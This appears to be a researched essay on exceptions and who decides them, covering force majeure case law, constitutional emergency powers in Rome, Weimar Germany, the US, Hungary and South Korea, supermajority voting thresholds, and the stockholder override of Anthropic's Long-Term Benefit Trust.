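These rulings predate the tariffs of April 2025, when, Quinn Emanuel note, a supplier of aircraft components declared force majeure because of new US tariffs. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, the tariffs imposed under an emergency powers law, as Clyde & Co report in *SCOTUS Invalidates Trump Administration's IEEPA Tariffs and US Administration Response* (2026). The UCC protects a seller who complied in good faith with a government order that later proves invalid, so the ruling would not necessarily defeat an otherwise valid excuse. But most claims based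 on tariffs would probably fail under the earlier rulings, because tariffs usually make delivery more expensive without preventing it.

### Events a party brings on itself

In 1980 the Dutch carrier Wijsmuller agreed to transport a drilling rig from Japan to the North Sea on one of two special barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*, whichever it chose. It planned to use the second, but that barge sank in January 1981. Wijsmuller had already scheduled the first for other customers, so it refused to carry the rig. The rig's owner alleged that Wijsmuller's negligence had caused the sinking, and the courts had to decide whether negligence, if proved, would prevent Wijsmuller from using the sinking as an excuse.

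In *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmüller B.V.* (1990), the contract let the carrier, Wijsmüller, cancel for force majeure, "accidents of the sea" and many other events. Lord Justice Bingham, in the Court of Appeal, accepted that these words could cover a sinking caused by negligence. But almost everything else on the list, such as war or the closure of the Suez Canal, could only happen independently of the carrier. He therefore read the clause as excluding events that the carrier or its staff could have prevented by reasonable care. Otherwise the carrier could have cancelled at no cost because of its own mistake.

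Wijsmuller's frustration argument failed even on the assumption that nobody had been negligent. According to Casemine's summary of the reasoning in *Lauritzen A/A v. Wijsmuller BV*, Wijsmuller could still have used the other barge, and its decision not to do so broke the chain of causation. This is harsh on a supplier who loses half its stock and cannot serve everyone. *Self-Induced Frustration and Force Majeure Clauses*, a law journal article on the earlier trial ruling, warned that such a supplier would probably be in breach of its contracts with the customers it could not fully supply. The American rule handles this better because it requires the seller to deliver what it can and divide it fairly among customers.

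Olam had sold corn to Holbud and could ship it from Ukraine or Romania. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Olam chose Ukrainian corn. Two days later it named a Ukrainian port that had already closed, and it then declared force majeure. According to the Commercial Court's judgment in *Olam Global Agri Pte Ltd v Holbud Ltd* (2025), a trade arbitration board held the declaration invalid because a seller cannot choose a port that an emergency has already closed and then rely on the closure.

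Holbud still recovered no substantial damages. Haynes Boone's *Invalid Force Majeure Notice?* explains that Holbud had sent its ship to other work before terminating the contract and could not prove that it could have collected the corn. Judicial review therefore deters false claims less than it seems to, since the injured party may defeat the force majeure claim without recovering substantial damages.

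A seller may also help to induce the government order that stops it from performing. Under the D.C. Code comments, that seller loses the excuse. A similar problem arises when AI developers cite as an excuse a race that their own releases have accelerated.

### How far a party must go to keep performing

An event excuses a party's failure to perform only if it caused that failure, and it doesn't count as the cause if the party could reasonably have prevented the failure. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court decided whether reasonable efforts to prevent a failure include accepting a substitute for what the contract promised.

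MUR had agreed to ship bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which was to pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, which made delays in dollar payments highly likely. MUR suspended the shipments and refused RTI's offer to pay in euros and bear any conversion costs. The contract excused only events that "reasonable endeavors" could not overcome, and RTI argued that accepting the euros would have overcome this one. Arbitrators agreed and awarded RTI the cost of hiring seven replacement ships.

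In *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024), the UK Supreme Court unanimously sided with MUR after two earlier appeals had produced opposite results. The judges held that reasonable endeavours are efforts to perform the contract as written, and that payment in euros was a different performance. They reasoned that a party gives up a valuable right only if the contract makes this clear. They also wanted to spare businesses an uncertain inquiry into whether a substitute would achieve the same result without harm.

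The ruling makes it easier for a party to know when it may stop performing, which is valuable when ships are waiting. But it lets a party rely on an obstacle it could have avoided without loss, and a party that already wants to leave the contract has an incentive to do so. The ruling applies only where the contract doesn't expressly say otherwise, so drafters who dislike it can require the affected party to accept any substitute that leaves that party no worse off.

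### Claims over Covid-19 and sanctions

Covid-19 was outside the parties' control, so courts looked closely at what each clause covered and what the pandemic had prevented. In *In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), a bankruptcy court in Chicago found that the governor's closure of dining rooms had triggered the force majeure clause in a restaurant's lease. But the restaurant could still use its kitchen for takeaway meals, so the court held it liable for about a quarter of the rent.

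SANDS's *On the Horizon* summarises a 2025 English shipping ruling on a clause about quarantine restrictions. The authorities had quarantined the ship because its crew was infected, not under a general restriction on vessels. The court held that the clause did not apply.

Sanctions cases have depended more on evidence. In *Tonzip Maritime v 2Rivers* (2025), a shipowner refused to load a cargo under a clause that depended on its own "reasonable judgment" about sanctions. The High Court held that speculation was not enough, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Commodities in Focus Weekly*. The owner had followed standard checking procedures, but the New Law Journal reports that the judge found other material the owner should have considered. The other side's counterclaim succeeded. So even when a clause lets the party that benefits make the first judgment, a court can review that judgment if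 the clause requires it to be reasonable.

Similarly, a Delhi court in 2026 upheld an arbitrator's rejection of claims that lacked cogent evidence of force majeure, according to LiveLaw's *Force Majeure Must Be Proved By Cogent Evidence, Not Mere Newspaper Reports* (2026).

### Closed lists and general wording

A closed list is predictable, but it covers only the events its drafters thought of. In one case under the CISG, a buyer could not obtain the currency it needed to pay, and lost because the exhaustive list in its contract did not include that event. A precise list works well when its drafters foresee what goes wrong. In 1983 an American appeals court excused a seller of refined oil products because the clause specifically covered a failure by the seller's own supplier, as Baker McKenzie's *United States* recounts.

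A list of events can also be too broad. A clause that excused parties whenever a war began would excuse even those who could easily perform because the war had no effect on their deliveries.

General wording, such as "any other cause beyond the party's control", can cover events nobody imagined. In *JN Contemporary Art v Phillips Auctioneers*, an American appeals court held in 2022 that Covid-19 fell within a clause that gave natural disasters, fire and war as examples but did not mention disease. But neither side knows what general wording covers until a judge decides. A party under pressure will read it generously, while American courts often read it narrowly. Kyocera's clause covered causes beyond its control "without limitation", yet the court did not excuse the company.

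The ICC's force majeure clause combines a general definition with a list of events, which is better than using either alone. The definition covers events that are not listed, and the list settles the easy questions of whether an event was foreseeable and within a party's control. Even when an event is listed, a party is not excused if it could have overcome the effects.

### One supplier with three excuses

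Suppose a supplier has promised to ship 1,000 pumps on 1 June for $100 each, under an English-law contract with the ICC clause. The supplier expected each pump to cost $80 to make.

The cost then rises by 60 percent, to $128 per pump. The supplier now faces a loss of $28,000 instead of a profit of $20,000, but it can still make and ship the pumps, so it has no force majeure claim. If the contract also contains the ICC hardship clause, the supplier can demand renegotiation if it proves that the burden is excessive and that it could not reasonably have anticipated or avoided the increase. There is no fixed percentage at which a cost increase becomes excessive.

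A storm closes the port from 25 May to 14 June. Under the clause, a natural disaster is presumed to be uncontrollable and unforeseeable, so the supplier only has to prove that it could not have overcome the effects. If the contract lets the supplier choose between two ports, it must use the open one. If the contract names only the closed port, the supplier need not accept the buyer's offer to collect the pumps elsewhere, under the reasoning in *RTI v MUR*. If the supplier gives prompt notice, it is excused for the delay until the port reopens. If it waits until 5 June to give notice, it is liable for the first days of delay.

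The supplier also withholds a bonus it owes its workers, and they strike. The ICC's list covers general labour disturbances, not a dispute at one factory, and the supplier could have prevented the strike by paying the bonus. A strike over a new pay demand would be harder to judge, because the court would have to decide whether a reasonable employer would have settled.

If the strike means the pumps are still unfinished on 14 June, the closed port does not excuse the supplier either, because the supplier would have missed the date even with the port open.

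## Who declares the emergency: constitutional emergency powers and their abuse

Contract law can let the party that benefits from an exception decide first whether it applies, because a court can correct that decision later. A government's declaration of emergency is harder to correct because the government often controls or can bypass the bodies that would have to correct it.

The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, report that nine out of ten countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions. Such provisions have to settle who declares the emergency, who confirms it, who receives extra powers and how those powers end. Governments have divided these jobs in very different ways:

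| | Who declares | Who confirms | Who gains powers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Republic, until 202 BC | A consul, usually on the Senate's advice | Nobody separately | A dictator, whom the consul names | When the task is done, or after six months |
| Germany, 1919–33 | The president | Nobody in advance | The president | The president ends it, or parliament demands it |
| United States, since 1985 | The president | Nobody | The president | The president ends it or fails to renew it, or Congress overrides a veto |
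| Hungary, since November 2022 | The government | Parliament, after 30 days | The government | The government ends it, or parliament refuses an extension |

### The Roman dictatorship

The Romans elected two consuls each year, who shared the highest office and could block each other. When a war or revolt called for a single commander, the Senate advised a consul to name a dictator, and by custom the consul chose someone other than himself. The dictator outranked every other official, so a consul who declared an emergency lost authority to the person he named. The dictator had to step down when he finished his task, and after six months at the latest.

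In Livy's history, Cincinnatus leaves his farm in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army and resigns the dictatorship on the sixteenth day. Livy wrote more than four centuries later and may have embellished the story. But the Romans appointed dozens of dictators over about three hundred years, often for routine duties such as holding an election, and the office did not become a tyranny in that time.

The Romans then left the dictatorship unused for more than a century. When Sulla revived it in 82 BC, he had already taken Rome with his own army, and the law appointing him set no time limit. Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC. Like Sulla, he controlled the people who appointed him.

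### Article 48 in Weimar Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president both declare an emergency and use the powers it triggered. If public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could take the measures necessary to restore them, use the army, and suspend seven basic rights, including freedom of speech and assembly. The president had to inform the Reichstag, the parliament, of the measures immediately and cancel them if it demanded so. The article also called for a law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one.

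Friedrich Ebert, the Weimar Republic's first president, used the emergency powers in Article 48 more than 130 times between 1919 and 1925. He used them against armed uprisings and, during the hyperinflation of 1923, for economic measures. The economic decrees probably helped the republic survive that year, but they set a precedent for treating economic trouble as a threat to public order.

In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the budget of the chancellor, Heinrich Brüning. President Paul von Hindenburg enacted its measures by decree, and the Reichstag voted to cancel them. Hindenburg then used a separate constitutional power to dissolve the Reichstag, and reissued the measures while it could not object. In the election that followed, the Nazi Party went from 12 seats to 107.

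After that, the Reichstag mostly let the decrees stand. The Social Democrats disliked Brüning's spending cuts but feared another election, and decrees spared them from voting for the cuts. By a common count, the Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 and 5 in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from 5 to 66. The depression was a real emergency, but in practice the trigger for decrees had become the government's lack of a majority, which could last for years.

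On 28 February 1933, the day after the Reichstag building burned, Hindenburg used Article 48 to suspend civil liberties indefinitely. The police arrested Communist deputies, which made it easier for Adolf Hitler, the new chancellor, to get a two-thirds vote for the Enabling Act in March. The act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, so the cabinet no longer depended on the president's decrees.

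### The US National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933, and that about 470 legal provisions gave presidents special powers in an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The act does not define an emergency, and the president still decides whether one exists. But the president must name the laws that supply the powers, and an emergency lapses after a year unless the president gives notice of renewal. Each house of Congress must also meet every six months to consider ending it. As first written, the act allowed simple majorities in both houses to end an emergency without the president's signature.

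Congress lost the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement because of a deportation case. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed a House of Representatives vote that had overruled an official decision to let a student stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can reverse such a decision only by passing a law, which it must send to the president to sign or veto. Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to comply in 1985, so a president can now veto a resolution ending their own emergency, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

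Congress had granted the emergency powers together with a way to stop them, but the ruling left only the powers intact. Drafters can guard against this by providing that a power lapses if a court strikes down the check on it.

The change mattered in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate voted 59 to 41, which would have ended it under the 1976 rules. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override the veto got 248 votes, 38 short. Leaders in Congress can also prevent a vote. The act sets deadlines in calendar days for considering a resolution, and in March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for certain tariff emergencies.

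The yearly renewal of US national emergencies has become a formality. Dozens remain in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, as Chief Justice Roberts noted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis, which ended in January 1981. A long emergency isn't necessarily an abuse, since many of these support sanctions that Congress broadly favours, but Congress could put those sanctions in ordinary law instead.

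The same case decided whether IEEPA allows tariffs. The statute lets a president block or regulate foreign transactions after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then placed tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The government argued that no court could review the declarations.

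The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs, holding that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. It did not decide whether drugs or trade deficits were emergencies. Roberts and two others in the majority added that Congress would not hand over its taxing power in vague words, even in an emergency law. Roberts wrote that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", quoting a 1952 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson.

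According to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the administration imposed replacement tariffs within hours of the ruling under another law, Section 122, which limits them to 15 percent and 150 days. The ruling therefore left the president with a narrower, temporary power, but it didn't make an emergency any harder to declare. Judges are more comfortable interpreting statutes than deciding whether the country is in danger.

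### Hungary's rule by decree

Hungary's emergency rules give parliament a larger role than American rules do, but for six years this made little difference. On 11 March 2020 Viktor Orbán's government declared a "state of danger" over Covid-19, which let it override acts of parliament by decree. Each decree would have lapsed after 15 days unless parliament approved it, but parliament approved all future decrees in advance. The government lifted the emergency in June and restored it in November.

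When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Hungary's government kept using its pandemic emergency powers. It issued 44 emergency decrees in the next three months, and at least two-thirds clearly concerned the war, according to Horváth's *Government by Decree* (2026). In May, parliament added war in a neighbouring country to the constitution's grounds for declaring an emergency, and the government declared a new one the same day.

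Since November 2022, such an emergency has expired after 30 days unless parliament authorises an extension. Each extension can last up to 180 days, and there is no limit on their number. Horváth compared three successive authorising acts and found their reasons almost word for word the same. All three acts repeated that the war and its consequences had not changed, without explaining why ordinary law could not deal with them.

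Horváth counted 1,081 emergency decrees up to the end of 2024, of which 455 departed from acts of parliament. At least a hundred had no discernible connection to the pandemic or the war. One cut the sales tax on hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses from 27 percent to 5 percent, citing the war. Another restricted teachers' right to strike, citing the pandemic. Horváth found published explanations for only ten decrees.

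Deciding that a decree has no connection to an emergency takes some judgment, and the law was so broad that the government could defend almost any decree. The government's use of the power also roughly followed the severity of the crisis. Emergency decrees outnumbered ordinary ones during the first wave of Covid-19, but made up less than a fifth of government decrees in the last nine months of 2024. But the government could still override parliament on almost any subject, long after it had begun doing so less often.

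The courts offered little resistance. According to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026), Hungary's Constitutional Court considered 24 challenges to emergency measures in 2025 and made no substantive decision in any of them. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped the other 15 because the government had already repealed the measures. A government can therefore avoid a ruling on most of its decrees by changing them often enough.

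From January 2026, Hungary's government could override laws only for a fixed period and only after a two-thirds vote in parliament, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary to tighten emergency powers as constitutional changes take effect*. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee called this safeguard largely illusory in *Same Old, Same Old* (2026), because the governing parties held two-thirds of the seats. On 3 February, the government ordered courts to end lawsuits over a levy that municipalities pay to the state. The Constitutional Court annulled the order on 6 May, more than three weeks after Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had lost an election.

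Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in that election (Wahl, *Hungary*, 2026). Magyar then asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency until 31 May. After six years, at least 160 decrees depended on the emergency and would lapse at once when it ended, which Magyar said would cause legal chaos. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) reports that the outgoing government declined. At its first sitting, the new parliament turned emergency decrees into ordinary law, including some of Orbán's price caps, and the state of danger expired on 13 May.

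A separate "state of crisis caused by mass migration", which dates from 2016, is still in force. Magyar's government had promised to restore the rule of law, but in September it extended the state of crisis until 31 December 2026. The conditions that could justify the measure are absent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026). Magyar argued that even a small legal change could open gaps in Europe's border protection and promised a lawful replacement, according to infoGyőr's *Magyar Péter* (2026).

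### Whether emergencies damage democracy

Germany and Hungary are notorious cases, so they are poor evidence of how often emergency powers go wrong. According to *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018), at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. The paper finds that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters when they face fewer hurdles to declaring one, which fits the economic argument that hurdles discourage use, but it finds no such effect for political turmoil. A government fighting its opponents probably has more to gain from emergency powers than one dealing with a flood, so the usual hurdles may be too low to deter it.

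Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and identified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate the constitution. Governments that needed approval from a second chamber of parliament were also more likely to violate it than those that didn't. This may be because each extra requirement is another rule that a government can break, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that second chambers make governments behave worse.

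*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020; journal version 2021) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise erode in a given year, that increase would mean 7 in 100. The 2019 edition, *When Democracy has a Fever*, put the increase at 59 percent for the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate is fairly sensitive to choices in the analysis.

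Emergencies could accompany democratic decline without causing it. A war or an economic collapse can produce both, and a leader who already plans to weaken the opposition may declare an emergency to do so. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this in 2019 when they compared emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it sicker.

The Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's rapid turn towards autocracy to 2010, ten years before the 2020 state of danger. The institute also describes how India's government used presidential orders that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree, so a leader may not need a formal emergency. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, considers emergency powers as one path from terrorism to democratic decline, but tentatively concludes that the growth of a repressive state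 apparatus and of populist politics matters more.

There is also evidence that states of emergency themselves cause harm. In Germany, the 1933 decree let the police arrest deputies who would have voted against the Enabling Act. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020), a study of 79 countries, found that a state of emergency generally leads to substantially more government repression. Countries already under one were also more likely to suffer further terrorist attacks, though this could be because governments declare emergencies when they expect more violence.

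Emergencies probably speed up democratic decline more often than they start it. The 75 percent figure likely overstates their effect, because leaders who want to dismantle democracy have more reason to declare them. A better test would compare countries that suffered similar shocks but whose existing rules made it easier or harder to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt's 2018 results suggest that this could work for natural disasters. It would be difficult for political turmoil, where the rules seem to have little influence on whether governments declare an emergency.

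### Whether law can bind an emergency

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that legal rules presuppose a normal situation and that no constitution can specify in advance when an emergency exists or what someone may do about it. At most, he believed, a constitution can indicate who may act. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). In 1932 Schmitt defended the national government in court after it used Article 48 to take over the state of Prussia, and he joined the Nazi Party the next year.

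Schmitt's politics don't refute his argument, and he is right that drafters cannot list every emergency, as contract lawyers know. But the person who declares the emergency need not be the one who gains power from it, and the Romans kept the two roles separate for centuries. A defender of Schmitt could reply that this separation lasts only while armed men respect it, as Sulla showed when he marched on Rome. That is true of every law, however, and most governments aren't in a position to do what Sulla did.

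Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency because it has better information and can act quickly and secretly. They say judges who interfere may do more harm than good. They also doubt that emergency powers permanently reduce liberty, since civil liberties have recovered after past American wars. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does.

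Some of the evidence supports them. Voters ended Orbán's rule after the courts and parliament had failed to restrain it, and Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments are less likely to declare emergencies in election years. But Hungarians had to wait four years between elections, and the governing party could use its emergency powers in the meantime. Elections are also unlikely to help an unpopular minority much. The executive's advantage in speed and information is greatest in the first days of a crisis, so it does little to justify a fifth year of emergency decrees on subjects such as sightseeing buses.

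Oren Gross's *Chaos and Rules* (2003) argues for leaving the law as it is and letting officials break it when they must. They would have to admit openly what they did, and the public would then ratify it or punish them. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court without first asking Congress, which authorised such suspensions two years later. Cicero, however, went into exile in 58 BC for executing conspirators without trial as consul in 63 BC, although the executions had been widely acclaimed at the time.

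This resembles the penalty economists propose for using an exception, and it falls personally on the official who decides, as Obstfeld recommended. The approach also avoids stretching ordinary law to cover the emergency. But frightened voters may ratify almost anything, and officials can keep secret what they would rather not defend. Hungarians re-elected Orbán with a two-thirds parliamentary majority in April 2022, two years after the first emergency decrees.

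In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman accepts that governments need extra powers after a terrorist attack and proposes procedures to limit those powers. They would lapse after a short time unless the legislature renewed them by a larger majority each time, and the opposition would control the committees overseeing them. Ackerman relies on political opponents because they have a motive to object that judges often lack. Critics worry that a lawful procedure for detaining people without normal safeguards would make such detentions more common.

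A two-thirds rule like Hungary's can fail to check a government when one party has enough seats to meet it alone. Weimar's president could dissolve parliament when it objected, and American presidents can veto a vote by Congress to end an emergency. South Korea's opposition-led assembly, by contrast, voted down a declaration of martial law within hours in 2024. As Schmitt would point out, procedure cannot guarantee that a government will obey, but it is much more likely to work when the government cannot dismiss, veto or outvote the people who have to confirm the emergency.

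## How many must agree: supermajority votes

Hungary's two-thirds rule is a supermajority requirement, meaning a proposal needs more than a simple majority to pass. Such a rule makes both good and bad uses of an exception harder to approve.

### What a higher threshold does

Suppose nine directors vote independently on whether to invoke an escape clause. Each votes yes with probability 0.3 if invoking it is unjustified and 0.8 if it is justified. The chance that at least *k* of them vote yes is the sum of C(9, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *j*) for *j* from *k* to 9, where *p* is each director's probability of voting yes and C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* directors out of nine.

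| Votes needed | Unjustified invocations approved | Justified invocations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 2% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 9% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 26% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 56% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 87% |

Requiring seven votes instead of five nearly eliminates unjustified approvals, but the board then blocks a quarter of the justified requests. Most of the benefit comes from the sixth vote. The seventh is worth requiring only if unjustified requests would together do more than eight times as much harm as justified ones would do good. In the earlier worked example, the ratio was about six to one, so six votes would be best.

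All of this assumes that the directors judge independently. If all nine share one bias and vote as one, they approve 30 percent of unjustified requests at any threshold. If they vote as one in a tenth of cases and independently in the rest, a seven-vote rule lets through 3.4 percent of unjustified requests, eight times as many as with full independence, and no threshold brings the figure below 3 percent. Directors who own the same stock and hear the same briefing from the same chief executive probably share a good deal of bias. Replacing a few of them with people who have no stake may prevent more unjustified approvals than requiring another vote.

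A higher threshold works much better against a loyal minority. Suppose four of the nine directors always vote yes and the other five judge independently. If approval takes five votes, the board approves 83 percent of unjustified requests. If it takes seven, the board approves 16 percent of them and blocks only 6 percent of justified ones. But if seven directors are loyal, a seven-vote rule doesn't constrain them, which was the problem in Hungary. A drafter should therefore set the threshold above the size of the largest group likely to vote together.

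Drafters also need to specify whether the threshold is a fraction of all seats or only of the members present. If a clause requires seven of nine directors and two seats are empty, the remaining seven must all agree, and they will block 79 percent of justified requests. Counting only those present avoids this, but lets a chair call the vote when opponents are away. A high threshold also lets a few holdouts demand something unrelated in return for their votes.

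### Starting and stopping

The effect of a threshold depends on what happens when a vote fails. If seven of nine directors must agree, any three can end an exception that lapses unless renewed, or prolong one that continues until it is voted down. With the same nine independent directors, an unjustified exception survives a vote 0.4 percent of the time if it lapses by default and 54 percent of the time if it continues by default.

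Exceptions should be harder to start or renew than to stop. The US National Emergencies Act works the opposite way in practice, because the president alone can declare an emergency, while Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to end it over a veto.

If an exception is easy to stop, a small group can end it while it is still needed, and people may be reluctant to rely on it because it could end at any moment. A high threshold for starting an exception does the most harm in a sudden emergency, when members may be unable to gather or may not yet know enough to be convinced. One way to reduce this harm is to make the exception easy to start for a short time and progressively harder to extend.

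### Ackerman's escalator

Bruce Ackerman's 2004 proposal for emergency powers after a terrorist attack works this way. He calls it a "supermajoritarian escalator", and The American Prospect published a version with specific numbers. The vote counts below assume that every member of Congress votes.

| Period | Approval needed in both houses | House votes | Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None; the president acts alone while Congress considers the matter | – | – |
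| Next two months | Simple majority | 218 | 51 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 261 | 60 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 305 | 70 |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 348 | 80 |

After about six and a half months, 21 senators could end the emergency by refusing to renew it, so the president would have to persuade much of the opposition to extend it. Ackerman didn't insist on these particular numbers, and he expected the escalator to end emergency powers fairly quickly except after the worst attacks.

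One objection to the escalator is that frightened legislators will meet any threshold. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Both votes exceeded 80 percent. In December 2005 the House voted to renew expiring parts of the act by only 251 to 174, or 59 percent, just short of the escalator's 60 percent step. This supports Ackerman's expectation that agreement fades, but the decline took four years, and his escalator works only if agreement fades within months.

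A government might also let one emergency lapse and declare another, which would return the required majority to its lowest level. Hungary's government replaced its pandemic emergency with a war emergency on the day parliament made this possible. The escalator would need a rule that a new declaration on similar facts starts at the threshold the old one had reached. Someone, most obviously a court, would have to judge whether the facts were similar.

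Other critics object to what the votes would authorise. Ackerman would let the government detain people for a limited time without the usual evidence against them, and compensate those who turned out to be innocent. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, says the proposal overlooks morality. A large majority doesn't make it fair to jail an innocent person, particularly if those likely to be jailed belong to a small minority that legislators can safely ignore. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, reject the idea that grave danger calls for setting the ordinary constitution aside.

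Ackerman answers that the realistic alternative is worse. He feared that each new attack would bring another round of repressive laws, and in his reply, *This Is Not a War* (2004), he warned of permanent damage to fundamental rights. This is a reasonable defence of time limits and rising thresholds, but it doesn't answer Cole's objection to the detentions themselves. A drafter can accept the escalator and still prohibit some powers regardless of the vote.

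### South Korea's martial law

At about 10:27 pm on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition of paralysing the state. He had met his ministers for about five minutes beforehand. A military decree then banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and soldiers broke windows to enter its building. Members climbed over fences to reach the chamber. At about 1 am, the 190 who got in, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. Yoon complied at about 4:30 am.

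South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all assembly members demand it. That meant 151 of 300, and opposition parties held 192 seats. The vote to end martial law was unanimous, with 190 in favor, but it would have fallen ten short if the constitution had required two-thirds of all members.

The president also could not veto the demand, and unlike Germany's president in 1930, he had no power to dissolve the assembly. Members did not have to wait for a court to decide whether the emergency was real, because the constitution let them end martial law for any reason.

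Even with these rules, the vote would have failed if soldiers had kept 40 more members out of the building. The Constitutional Court later said the assembly was able to act because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. An organisation can reduce the risk of a blocked vote by letting members vote remotely and ensuring that whoever invoked the exception doesn't control the meeting.

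Removing Yoon from office was harder than ending martial law. Impeachment required 200 votes, and the first attempt failed on 7 December when most of his party walked out. A second attempt passed a week later with 204 votes. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him on 4 April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, which he appealed. The higher threshold suited impeachment because removing an elected president is permanent, while an assembly that wrongly ends martial law can allow it again.

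### Who can overrule Anthropic's Trust

Supermajorities can also protect a body meant to keep a company to its commitments. The AI developer Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust for this purpose. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and apart from their role in approving risk reports, they influence it mainly by choosing directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that the Trust elects four of the seven directors. The Trust has seats for five trustees, who choose their own successors.

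According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders can override the trustees and change the Trust and its powers without their consent. No triggering event is needed. The required supermajorities increase as the Trust gains power, on the theory that the company will have more experience by then and the stakes will be higher. Ackerman's thresholds also rise over time, but here the higher threshold protects the safety body, the Trust.

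Anthropic calls the provision a failsafe and describes the Trust as an experiment it was unlikely to get right on the first try. Existing trustees choose new ones, so without an override nobody could correct a Trust that had become incompetent or had fallen under someone else's influence. The provision also reassures investors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says it safeguards stockholders' interests against the trustees' actions.

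Critics replied that nobody could judge a supermajority without knowing its size. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that the company had disclosed little about the override. If a few investors such as Amazon and Google held enough of the stock, they might reach the threshold easily. In October 2026, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no stockholder override in the company's charter and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was still private. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that later that month Anthropic filed the trust agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. The filing largely answers the complaint about secrecy.

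The sale also changed who holds the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out several classes of stock:

- The Trust's Class T share elects a majority of the board and has no vote on general stockholder matters.
- Seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the general vote.
- Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters.
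- Public investors buy Class A shares, with one vote each.
- Business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no vote unless the law requires one.

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, so the original worry about them is now much weaker. The founders are the more likely source of an override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, but not the founders alone. On this reading, the employees' vote is an important check.

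Employees' votes may be a weak check on the founders. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), any four of the seven founders can decide how the founders' share of the votes is cast. Employees work for a company that the founders run, and they lose their voting stock if they join a rival. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees revolted and he was back within days (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A later review found that the dismissal was not about safety, so the episode is weak evidence of how employees would vote on a safety question. But it shows that a workforce can side overwhelmingly with management against the body that oversees it.

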